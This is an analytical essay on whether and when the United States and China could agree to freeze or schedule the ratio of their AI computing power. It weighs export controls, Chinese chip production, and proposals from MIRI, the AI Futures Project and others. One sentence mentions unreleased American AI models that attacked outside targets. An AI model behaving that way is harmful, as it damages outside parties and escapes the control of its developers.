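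That influence works only as long as China wants the chips. Huang said in the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants". By the time Trump agreed to sales of the H200, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, blames the controls for pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers, though he notes Beijing's long effort to become self-sufficient. The stronger that effort is, the less a change in American policy could do to restore China's dependence.

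Huang was more guarded in his testimony to the Senate two days later. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he set out the principle that America should get the best chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Ratios of 2 to 1 and 12 to 1 would both satisfy this principle, so an American government that followed it could let its lead shrink a long way before it had any reason to sign a freeze.

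Nvidia could gain a lot, though it currently earns little from the sales to China that Washington allows. In 2025 Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, but H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. President Trump may have a stake too. Porter (2026) reports in *Trump hands the tech bros control over policy* that Trump owns Nvidia stock and demanded Huang's reinstatement after Nvidia's board pushed him out in November.

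David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's AI adviser at the White House, defended Huang during that episode and called his removal a win for Anthropic's allies. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the United States could lose it through overregulation. His estimate is close to McGuire's eight months, but Sacks is more worried about American regulators, while McGuire is more worried about American chips.

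### The case for an early deal

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants to reverse the order. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that the United States should first pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks American developers should resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

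Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks a year or two would help a great deal, and a longer lead could supply that. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. No plausible American lead is that long, so the time has to come from an agreement.

Under the waiting rule, the risk that a deal would remove depends on how much safer the United States could make AI by slowing down at home. If that were enough to make AI safe, a deal with China would add little, and Washington could wait for a better ratio. If it were far from enough, almost all of the danger would remain until China signed. Two people who disagree on this point could therefore want a treaty at times years apart, even if they agree on every chip forecast and on how dangerous AI is.

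Lifland's organisation sells neither chips nor AI models, but it publishes forecasts of rapid AI progress, and its influence depends partly on people taking those forecasts seriously.

### What Washington has done

American conduct in late 2026 is closest to McGuire's advice. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule on rented compute, which BIS then issued. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, has said that keeping the American lead in AI is critical. Nanos and colleagues say that "the status quo is not coming back", referring to the policy before the scandal over Huang.

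Congress is pushing in the same direction. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, who takes over the committee in January, agreed. But she also wants to rein in AI development in the United States, which puts her closer to Amodei than to anyone who simply wants to race.

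Neither party's leader on the committee treated the controls as something to trade for Chinese restraint, nor does Bessent in his dialogue. An American government that valued only its share of compute should be eager to make that trade, because it has so little share left to gain. The tightening makes more sense if officials value the ratio or the lead in models. It would also make sense if they never considered a freeze and were trying to stop sales that both parties regard as dangerous.

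### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Beijing's view of Amodei's plan is less clear than headlines suggest. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". But the Global Times article that Stan uses as a source says the ministry spoke days before Amodei published, in reply to American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models. If Global Times has the order right, the ministry wasn't responding to the essay.

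The scholars Global Times interviewed responded to Amodei's plan. Xiang Ligang, who writes about telecoms and technology policy, found it contradictory because Amodei wanted China's cooperation in slowing AI while trying to slow China in particular. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed to Anthropic's competition with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said technology companies have strong incentives to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is.

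Global Times is a state newspaper and chose whom to quote, so these comments show which objections Beijing is willing to publish. None of the three scholars said that China should wait until it was stronger. But a government that was waiting would be unlikely to say so, because that would encourage Washington to hurry or to demand better terms.

McGuire describes the only formal AI dialogue between the two governments under Biden, held in 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, and China sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls. McGuire sees this as proof that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. But he was working for one of the two sides, and he doesn't say that the Chinese made removing the controls a condition for more talks. In 2026 Beijing agreed to a new dialogue while the controls were still in place, and Xi met Trump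 in Shenzhen days after Washington tightened them. So Beijing is willing to talk about AI safety without regaining access to the chips, even if it would want that access before accepting limits.

### What Beijing buys and builds

Chinese spending looks like preparation for a long contest. In May 2024 the government launched the third round of its national chip fund, worth $47 billion. It has since steered companies away from Nvidia, most recently by discouraging purchases of the H200.

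That choice substantially reduced China's compute. With a million more H200s, its share at the end of 2026 would have been about 11.4%, compared with 8.8% if it gained no foreign chips that year. By these figures, Beijing would have given up more than a fifth of the share it could have had. The true loss was smaller because it approved some purchases and companies found other foreign chips. A government that expected AI to settle the balance of power by 2028 would be unlikely to give up so much, but one planning for the 2030s might do so to build up Huawei.

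Chinese companies have wanted American chips more urgently than their government has. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow self-sufficiency. Companies also kept renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia until Washington stopped them. Beijing may have felt able to reject H200s partly because its developers could still use better chips abroad.

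Washington has now closed most of that route. Huxiu's *特朗普改口或撤回支持，黄仁勋15小时拷问妥协，东南亚算力中转站彻底落幕* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance plan to move part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. It also reports that DeepSeek has released production software for running models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that the developer MiniMax designed its M4 model with Ascend and Alibaba chips in mind. The article predicts short-term strain on research and a lasting shift of money and engineers to Chinese hardware. Such a shift would raise China's expected growth in the 2030s more than its share in 2027, giving Beijing more reason to wait.

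### Why Beijing might hold back

Nobody has publicly offered Beijing a fixed ratio, so any explanation of why it would refuse one has to be based on how it has treated other limits. Four explanations fit at least some of that record, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Why Beijing might refuse | If forecasts for Chinese chips get worse | If inspection gets easier | What it might still accept |
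|---|---|---|---|
| It expects its share to grow | Becomes keener to sign | Changes little | A deal that lets its share rise |
| It rejects second place on principle | Still refuses | Still refuses | Equality, or limits that state no ratio |
| It distrusts inspections and a stronger partner | Changes little, or becomes warier | Becomes keener | Limits it can check for itself |
| It doubts that AI will be decisive | Changes little | Changes little | Almost any ratio, in return for trade concessions |

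McGuire's argument rests on the first explanation, but his evidence concerns AI models, where China is eight months behind. Its lag in chips is much larger. Someone who expects China to match American models with an eighth of the chips should find a freeze on chips fairly easy to accept. Global Times quotes the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, saying China could catch up with American model makers this year. An official who believed that would have less reason to hold out for more chips.

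Growth in chips can explain a refusal to freeze the ratio if Beijing is looking well beyond 2030 or believes Huawei's roadmap. Its investment is consistent with both. If Beijing simply accepted Epoch AI's forecasts to 2030, it would want a freeze soon. Its public silence is weak evidence that it doesn't accept them, though it might be hiding its eagerness.

The second explanation is that China would object to a permanent second place whenever the freeze took effect. Salib holds this view, and Beijing's insistence in 2020 that the United States first come down to China's nuclear level supports it. The reaction to Amodei is weaker evidence, because Xiang objected to a plan to widen the gap. Someone who objects to that could still accept the current gap, particularly if the alternative was a wider one.

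Chinese military writing shows some distrust of a stronger partner. According to McGuire, leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions to the United States. He cites them to show that China can't be trusted to keep an agreement, but their views also show why China might not trust the United States to keep one. In 2025, Washington blocked sales of the H20 chip to China, then agreed to license them within about four months. Less than a year after it allowed sales of the H200, some members of Congress tried to end such sales. A freeze would require China to hold back factories that take years to build, in exchange for promises that a new president could drop within weeks.

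Inspections would add to the distrust. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to detect smuggled chips and, according to EconoTimes, plans to use it on more than 100,000 processors in data centres run by foreign cloud companies. Similar software could count chips under a freeze, but if an American company supplied it, Beijing would worry about what else it recorded.

The fourth explanation is that Chinese leaders expect less from AI. Liu's remarks about hype fit this, as do turning away H200s and Beijing's "AI+" programme, which Anthropic describes as giving priority to spreading AI through the economy and the state. Some Americans share the doubt. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why it should count for more than manufacturing, energy and engineering talent. If Beijing thinks this way,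 it sees little danger in going without a freeze, but it would also lose little by signing one.

Some people in China are more worried. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who, after Anthropic released a model that could find software flaws by itself, compared China to someone sharpening swords while the other side sets up a machine gun. We can't tell from one analyst what the leadership believes, but this reaction suggests that a few more such models could change its mind.

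The present record can't show whether Beijing expects its share of compute to grow or distrusts Washington, because either motive would lead to similar behavior. Events in the next two years could make the difference clearer. The November rule reduced the compute that China can rent but did not affect its chip factories. The MATCH Act, if a new Congress revives it, would put pressure on those factories. If Beijing is waiting for its share to grow, the first measure should make it less willing to negotiate and the second more willing. If it mainly distrusts Washington or refuses to accept second place, both measures should make it less willing. If it doubts that AI is decisive, neither should affect its position on AI limits much, though it might still retaliate over trade.

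Chinese memory production offers another test of why Chinese officials are reluctant to limit compute. If CXMT falls far behind its schedule in 2027 and officials begin to ask for limits on both sides' compute, they were probably reluctant because they expected Chinese production to grow. If they are still just as reluctant after two bad years for Chinese chipmaking, they must have another reason.

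### Why Washington might hold back

American reluctance also has several possible causes. One is the waiting rule, under which a government that values the ratio or its lead in models should want to wait while both are growing. A freeze signed during that period would mainly restrain the United States. If the two countries had frozen the ratio at 8 to 1 at the end of 2025, and China added only the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that its own companies are likely to make in 2026, the United States could add only 8.8 million that year instead of the 16 million it is on course to add.

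The other way to hold that ratio was to let China import another 900,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as the H200 rule allowed. Nvidia would have gained from those imports. Amodei opposes chip sales, so he would have had to accept slower American construction to hold the ratio. The American companies that shape this debate might therefore disagree about how to carry out a freeze even if they agreed on the ratio.

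Commercial influence has slowed enforcement. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it held off restricting the firm for months despite pressure from Bessent and others. The department acted only after the scandal broke. Washington then tightened its controls but still showed no interest in a freeze, so Nvidia's wish to sell to China can't be the main obstacle. The main obstacle might be American companies' wish to keep building at home, because a freeze could cut into that business, which is far larger than their sales to China.

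Distrust of China is another possible explanation. McGuire says that any agreement limiting China's AI would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to keep it. Amodei shares some of this doubt. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he would consider a temporary halt if other major countries joined, but questions whether it could last. The objection is weaker for compute than for most other things a treaty might limit, because inspectors can count chips. It still has some force, since American analysts don't know to within a million H100-equivalents how many smuggled chips China already has.

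If distrust is the main reason Washington isn't more interested in a freeze, its interest should grow as inspection methods improve, and it should already be funding research on them. If officials instead believe that domestic rules can make AI safe enough, another serious incident at an American company should change their minds faster than any new way of counting chips.

The clearest test of the timing explanation should come at the end of 2027, when Rhodium Group expects the ratio under managed access to peak at 7 to 1 before falling. A government that had been waiting for a better ratio would then have no reason to keep waiting, and should start asking Beijing for a freeze. If the ratio falls through 2028 and Washington still hasn't asked, its reluctance must have a cause other than the expected ratio. Congress may provide earlier evidence. If it limits AI development at home in 2027,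 as Warren wants, but refuses to discuss any joint limit with China, then American leaders can accept restraint but are unwilling to agree to joint limits with Beijing.

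## Choosing terms both sides could sign early

Under most forecasts, a permanent freeze at the current ratio gives at least one government a reason to hold out. Negotiators could weaken that reason by letting the ratio change over time, limiting how long the agreement lasts, or having Washington offer chips or threaten to withhold them. None of this works unless inspectors can find hidden chips. The agreement would also have to limit dangerous AI development directly, because counting hardware alone would remove little of the risk of waiting.

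### A ratio that changes on a schedule

Suppose the two governments sign in 2027 at 7 to 1 and agree to raise China's share in equal yearly steps until the ratio reaches 5 to 1 at the end of 2030. The ratio would be 6.2 to 1 at the end of 2028 and 5.5 to 1 a year later. The next table compares both this schedule and a permanent freeze at 7 to 1 with Rhodium Group's four paths without a deal. Each figure is the lowest yearly risk at which a government that values its share should sign instead of holding out until the end of 2030. "Any" means it should sign however small the risk.

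| Ratio without a deal, 2027 to 2030 | China, fixed 7 to 1 | China, 7 to 1 moving to 5 to 1 | US, fixed 7 to 1 | US, 7 to 1 moving to 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 5 | 10% | Any | Any | Any |
| 7 to 3 | 23% | 14% | Any | Any |
| 12 to 5 | 10% | Any | Any | Any |
| 12 to 17 | Any | Any | 2.5% | 4.2% |

If Beijing expects a ratio of 5 to 1 anyway, the schedule gives it the same share without the risk, so it has no reason to wait. If it expects 3 to 1, it should still wait unless the risk is above 14%. At a risk of 5%, the schedule would have to reach about 3.6 to 1 for Beijing to sign.

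Under the schedule, Washington would end up with 83% of the combined total, compared with 87.5% under a fixed ratio. On the first three paths, its share would fall at least that far without a deal, so signing would not lower it. On the last path, signing would lower its share by 11 percentage points. A US government that valued the ratio itself and expected 17 to 1 would sign the schedule only if the yearly risk were above 41%, compared with 30% for a fixed ratio of 7 to 1.

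These figures assume that China gets its scheduled share, which its own factories probably couldn't supply. Suppose the United States has 56 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 and China has 8 million, and the American total grows by half in 2028, to 84 million. At 6.2 to 1, China's share would be 13.5 million, so it would have to add 5.5 million in a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million in 2028 with Chinese memory, and other Chinese firms might make another 250,000. To keep the ratio, the United States would have to either let China buy more than 4 million or stop at about 57 million itself, adding hardly any chips that year.

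Negotiators could avoid this problem by writing the schedule as ceilings, as the Washington Naval Treaty did with tonnage. The United States could then go up to 84 million and China up to 13.5 million, but neither would be promised that it would get there. Ceilings would let two governments with opposite forecasts sign the same text. Chinese officials who trust Huawei's roadmap would expect to fill their quota, while American officials who doubt it would expect the real ratio to stay near 9 to 1. If Beijing privately shared those doubts, it would have little to gain by waiting.

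One of those forecasts will turn out wrong, and the disappointed side will then want new terms. Because of the commitment problem, the promises about later steps are also the easiest to break. A US president who takes office in January 2029 would inherit a predecessor's promise to let China's share rise that December and again a year later, even though the United States would have received most of its benefits by then. China could protect itself by linking some of its own obligations to each step. For example, it could open more sites to inspectors only after its ceiling had gone up.

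### Short terms and renewal

A government that expects to grow risks less by signing a two-year deal than a permanent one. The two countries have some experience with short deals. In October 2025, their presidents met in South Korea and suspended parts of their dispute over tariffs and rare earths for a year. That truce did not change American controls on AI chips (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025, *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI*).

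On one path, the ratio would fall from 7:1 to 3:1 by 2030, with a yearly risk of 5%. A freeze could instead hold the ratio at 7:1 for two years from the end of 2027 but let Chinese firms keep building factories. If China could then jump to the 25% share it would have reached anyway, it would have faced one year of risk instead of three.

| Terms from the end of 2027 | Expected value to China | Expected value to the US |
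|---|---|---|
| No agreement until the end of 2030 | 21.5 | 64.6 |
| Two-year freeze, factories continue | 23.8 | 71.3 |
| Permanent freeze at 7 to 1 | 12.5 | 87.5 |

Both sides do better with the short freeze than with none. But Washington, whose share is shrinking, does much worse than under a permanent freeze and bears most of the loss from a short term. It would try to recover some of that loss by freezing factories too. China would then reach 25% two years late and still face three years of risk, so it would have no reason to sign. The negotiators would probably argue more about factories than about the ratio.

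An expiry date also lets both sides prepare for the end of the freeze. Chinese firms stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before the American controls of 2024 took effect, and they could do the same before a freeze expired. American companies could build data centres with power and cooling but no chips. A long notice period helps because it gives the other side warning of a withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, which Japan gave in December 1934. This didn't stop Japan from leaving, but it gave the other navies time to plan.

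The two sides could use the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* to help decide how often to review the terms. It describes a pause on AI capability research during which each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months, which makes cheating faster over time. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch the paused leader, but after two years it would need less than six months. In the example, monitoring is worth its cost only while the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond, so voluntary cooperation can last through month 18.9.

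That figure depends on invented costs and payoffs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If both countries also commit to matching amounts of safety research, cooperation lasts through month 25.5. Cooperation ends because computing power keeps growing, and that matters more than the exact month. A review every year or so would let the two sides strengthen inspections before the time to respond became too short.

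In the same model, the country that is behind becomes harder to deter as the two sides move towards equality. With as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Narrowing the ratio from 7-to-1 to 5-to-1 would have a much smaller effect, but a schedule that ended at parity would need far better inspections at the end than at the start.

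### Chips in exchange for limits

American export policy already has some of the tools needed to manage the ratio. The AI Frontiers proposal by Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan puts the American advantage at roughly 10 to 1 and suggests aiming for 8 or 9 to 1. Washington would allow China to buy only a limited number of chips, about as good as the best that Chinese firms can make in quantity. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter version in which sales stop whenever the ratio drops below 10 to 1 and resume when it rises above that.

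With 31 million H100-equivalents in the United States at the end of 2026 and 3 million in China, Moolenaar's rule would leave room for only about 100,000 more in China. A target of 9 to 1 would leave room for about 440,000, and 8 to 1 for about 900,000.

Errors in the count could easily be larger than these amounts. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated 800,000. The difference is about 450,000 H100-equivalents. If the lower figure were right, the ratio would be about 12 to 1 instead of 10.3 to 1, and Moolenaar's rule would allow more than five times as many sales. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that a mistake would affect a whole year of orders, and that the chips would stay in use long after anyone corrected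 the mistake.

If the United States did this as its own policy, China would not have to give anything in return. In a treaty, Washington could promise to sell China enough chips to hold an agreed ratio, and Beijing would accept limits on its most dangerous AI work in exchange. Beijing would then have less reason to wait, because it would immediately get chips that its own factories might not match for years. Washington would give up a few percentage points of its share of AI computing power and the chance of a wider lead.

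So far, though, Washington has eased its export controls in exchange for money. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China for 15% of the revenue, after Trump had asked for 20% (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). That December it allowed sales of better chips for 25%. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that Trump had won the October truce without offering any chips, then allowed the December sales six weeks later, apparently getting nothing from China in return. Each such concession leaves Washington less to trade for limits on AI.

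The October truce included one direct exchange of controls, which TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) summarises as a freeze for a freeze. Washington suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and Beijing paused its new restrictions on rare earths. Either government could bring its rule back within days, so neither had to trust the other much.

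Trading chips for limits on Chinese laboratories would be a less even exchange, because Washington can't take back a chip it has sold, while Beijing could drop the limits at any time. Renting out computing power would have the opposite problem, since Washington could cut it off in a day. Small instalments would reduce both risks. American companies could sell one batch of chips after each successful inspection, so that neither side ever had much more at stake than the other.

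Beijing may not want the chips enough for any of this to matter. It discouraged purchases of the H200 and reportedly planned to exclude approved American chips from its subsidy programmes, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment expected Beijing to make customers keep buying from Huawei and let foreign chips fill the gaps.

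Chipmaking equipment would tempt China more. Without a treaty, selling China that equipment would raise the share of computing power it expects to have in the 2030s and give it more reason to hold out. Under a ceiling that China respected, extra factories couldn't raise its share, so the United States would give up less by easing export controls on the equipment. But if the treaty collapsed, China would still have the factories and could use them to raise its share.

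### Threatening tighter controls

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib want Washington to use the threat of throttling China's AI to get a deal in which China paces its AI development along with the United States and Washington refrains from throttling it. Their subtitle is "Trade Throttling for Pacing". They wrote in October 2026, soon after unreleased American models had attacked outside targets and the heads of three AI companies had called for a slowdown. A slowdown shared with China would reduce those dangers for both countries, but Goldstein and Salib think China won't agree to one that keeps it in second place permanently.

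Rhodium Group's scenarios give a rough idea of what such a threat could achieve. Suppose Washington offers a freeze at today's ratio of 6 to 1. If refusing means a return to managed access and Chinese production grows strongly, China can expect a ratio of 3 to 1 by 2030, so it should refuse unless the yearly risk is above 14%. If refusing means strict enforcement, the same growth in production gives China only 5 to 1, so it should sign if the risk is above 4%. If production is weak, the threat lowers this threshold from 4% to zero. In theory, then, the threat makes China willing to sign much earlier.

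Carrying out the threat has nearly the opposite effect, because once the ratio reaches 12 to 1, a China that expects strong production should hold out at any risk up to 26%. The threat therefore works best while Washington still offers today's ratio and has not yet imposed the penalty. The November rule on rented compute has already imposed part of the penalty, and Washington made Beijing no offer alongside it.

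Threats could also push Beijing further towards self-reliance. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the October 2022 chip controls "turbocharged" China's drive for it, though the Carnegie Endowment notes the strategy is much older than the controls.

*GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models analyse policy, simulated those controls with models playing 13 governments, companies and other groups. The model playing China's government preferred to keep the controls and present them as a mandate for self-reliance. The players formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese players. This is weak evidence because the models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, learned from years of commentary that makes the self-reliance argument.

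A better test is how much extra production the threat would have to provoke before it backfired. At a yearly risk of 5%, China gains by 2030 from refusing today's 6 to 1 only if it can get the ratio below about 4.7 to 1, which Rhodium Group's strong production case doesn't achieve under strict enforcement. By the end of 2035, getting below 3.5 to 1 would be enough. So the threat should work if the Chinese government thinks the next four years will decide the matter, but could easily fail if it is building for the 2030s. Beijing's coolness towards the H200 suggests it is building for the 2030s.

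To move a government like that, Washington would have to threaten the factories themselves. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, identifies one way to do this, which is to restrict the servicing that American and allied companies still provide for chipmaking tools in China. Chiu argues that this servicing speeds up China's work on its new immersion lithography machines, which print chips with deep ultraviolet light and aren't ready for production. Existing US rules would allow Washington to restrict it. A threat to do so would lower the share China expects after 2030 as well as before. However, allied companies would lose business, and Beijing would learn how urgently it needs engineers of its own.

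Threats don't answer China's objection to second place. A Townhall columnist recalls in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that he mentioned US–Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter alesziegler suggests that China, like the United States, would not accept a subordinate position in AI, and expects either a continuing race or a deal that sets the same ceiling on AI capabilities for both. Such a ceiling doesn't require equal numbers of chips, so an agreement could treat the two countries alike without stating a compute ratio.

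### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal of that kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Countries would move their chips into monitored data centres, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside them. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries.

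The main text sets no national shares. Its limits are the same for everyone and so low that the ratio hardly matters. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and both countries have millions. An American advantage of 7 to 1, or even 17 to 1, wouldn't let the United States train a larger model than China could.

Both sides would therefore have less reason to wait. Extra chips would still be useful for running existing AI systems, but they would no longer help either country build better ones, so a slightly larger share of computing power would be worth less. China would give up its chance to overtake the United States, but the United States would give up more, because it leads in both chips and models and couldn't use either lead to pull further ahead.

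The ratio would matter again if the agreement broke down. Scher and colleagues propose tracking newly made chips without dividing them between countries, so each side could keep adding to its stock and would start any new race with whatever it had by then. Their proposed export controls mainly target countries outside the agreement. Washington and Beijing would have to decide for themselves whether American controls on China should continue, and that decision would largely determine the ratio.

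The agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. In Fearon's model, states take a long time to agree on lasting terms, mostly because each holds out for the version it prefers. Identical limits leave less to hold out for. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet. They also argue that waiting makes an agreement harder to carry out, because chips will spread to more places and the supply-chain bottlenecks that make inspection practical may loosen.

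### Plan A

The AI Futures Project presents its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, mainly as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China sign an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose writer contributed to the plan, the two countries would take joint control of new chips, find about 98.5% of existing ones and move these to data centres that the other side can inspect. They would also raise a common limit on AI capabilities at the same time and rate.

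Plan A lets the ratio of US to Chinese AI computing power change greatly. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the shares of world compute at the start and end of the plan, and the shares for the reserve that each country keeps in "cold storage".

| | US | China | Other countries | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 to 1 |
| In use in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 to 1 |
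| Cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 to 1 |

As Forethought describes Plan A, only the reserve would keep the ratio that existed at signing. The reserve exists because each country would place its data centres where the other could destroy them, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. If either side cheated, the other could destroy its working chips and expect the same in return. Only the reserves would survive, so the ratio would return to 10 to 1.

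On these terms, Beijing would have little reason to wait, because its share of the two countries' combined AI computing power would rise from 9% to 36%. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would sign partly because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". One critic doubted that China thinks it is losing. An author at the AI Futures Project replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind usually wants one.

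Washington would make most of the concessions. If the ratio would stay at 10 to 1 until 2040 without a deal, a US government that valued its share should accept Plan A if the deal removed a yearly risk of more than about 3%. A government that valued the ratio should accept only if the deal removed a yearly risk of more than 16%. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks the terms that make the plan attractive to China are the ones most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Forethought is broadly sympathetic to the plan but would prefer a version that did more to preserve the current balance, because Plan A would leave China in a much stronger position if the deal failed.

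The plan might well fail. Friedman reports that the plan's own estimates are only a 3–15% chance that it happens at all and about a 48% chance that the deal collapses or suffers serious damage within ten years, or about 6.5% a year. At that rate, even the three-year schedule from 7:1 to 5:1 would have an 18% chance of failing before its last step.

Forethought worries that a collapse of Plan A would set off a faster AI takeoff than if there had been no plan. Plan A restrains software while chips multiply, by about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that, without restraints, every tenfold increase in compute makes AI improve itself about five times as fast. By that estimate, a breakdown in 2033 would lead to a takeoff 25 times as fast as one without the plan, and a breakdown in 2040 to one about 600 times as fast. *Agreements Have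 a Clock* gives a reason to worry that the plan would collapse, since its pause on frontier development is supposed to last five years, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in that paper's main example.

The threat to destroy data centres is meant to prevent a breakdown, but Forethought doubts that either country would carry it out. By the 2030s, doing so would wreck much of that country's own economy. China would have an extra reason to hesitate, because the reserve that protects the United States if the deal collapses means the destruction would cut China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth.

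Forethought suggests starting the other way round, by banning new chips and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to the plan suggested something similar and estimated that heavy restrictions on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of the plan's authors called this variant competitive with the published version. It would slow the growth that makes a collapse dangerous, but China could no longer increase its share by building more chips. If the treaty let each side keep its existing chips, the ratio would stay where it was at signing for as long as the treaty lasted, so the signing date would matter more than under any of the other terms.

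The two governments could still agree to change the ratio without adding any chips. In the earlier example, where the United States has 56 million H100-equivalents and China has 8 million, moving from 7:1 to 5:1 would require the United States to transfer about 2.7 million to China, less than 5% of its stock.
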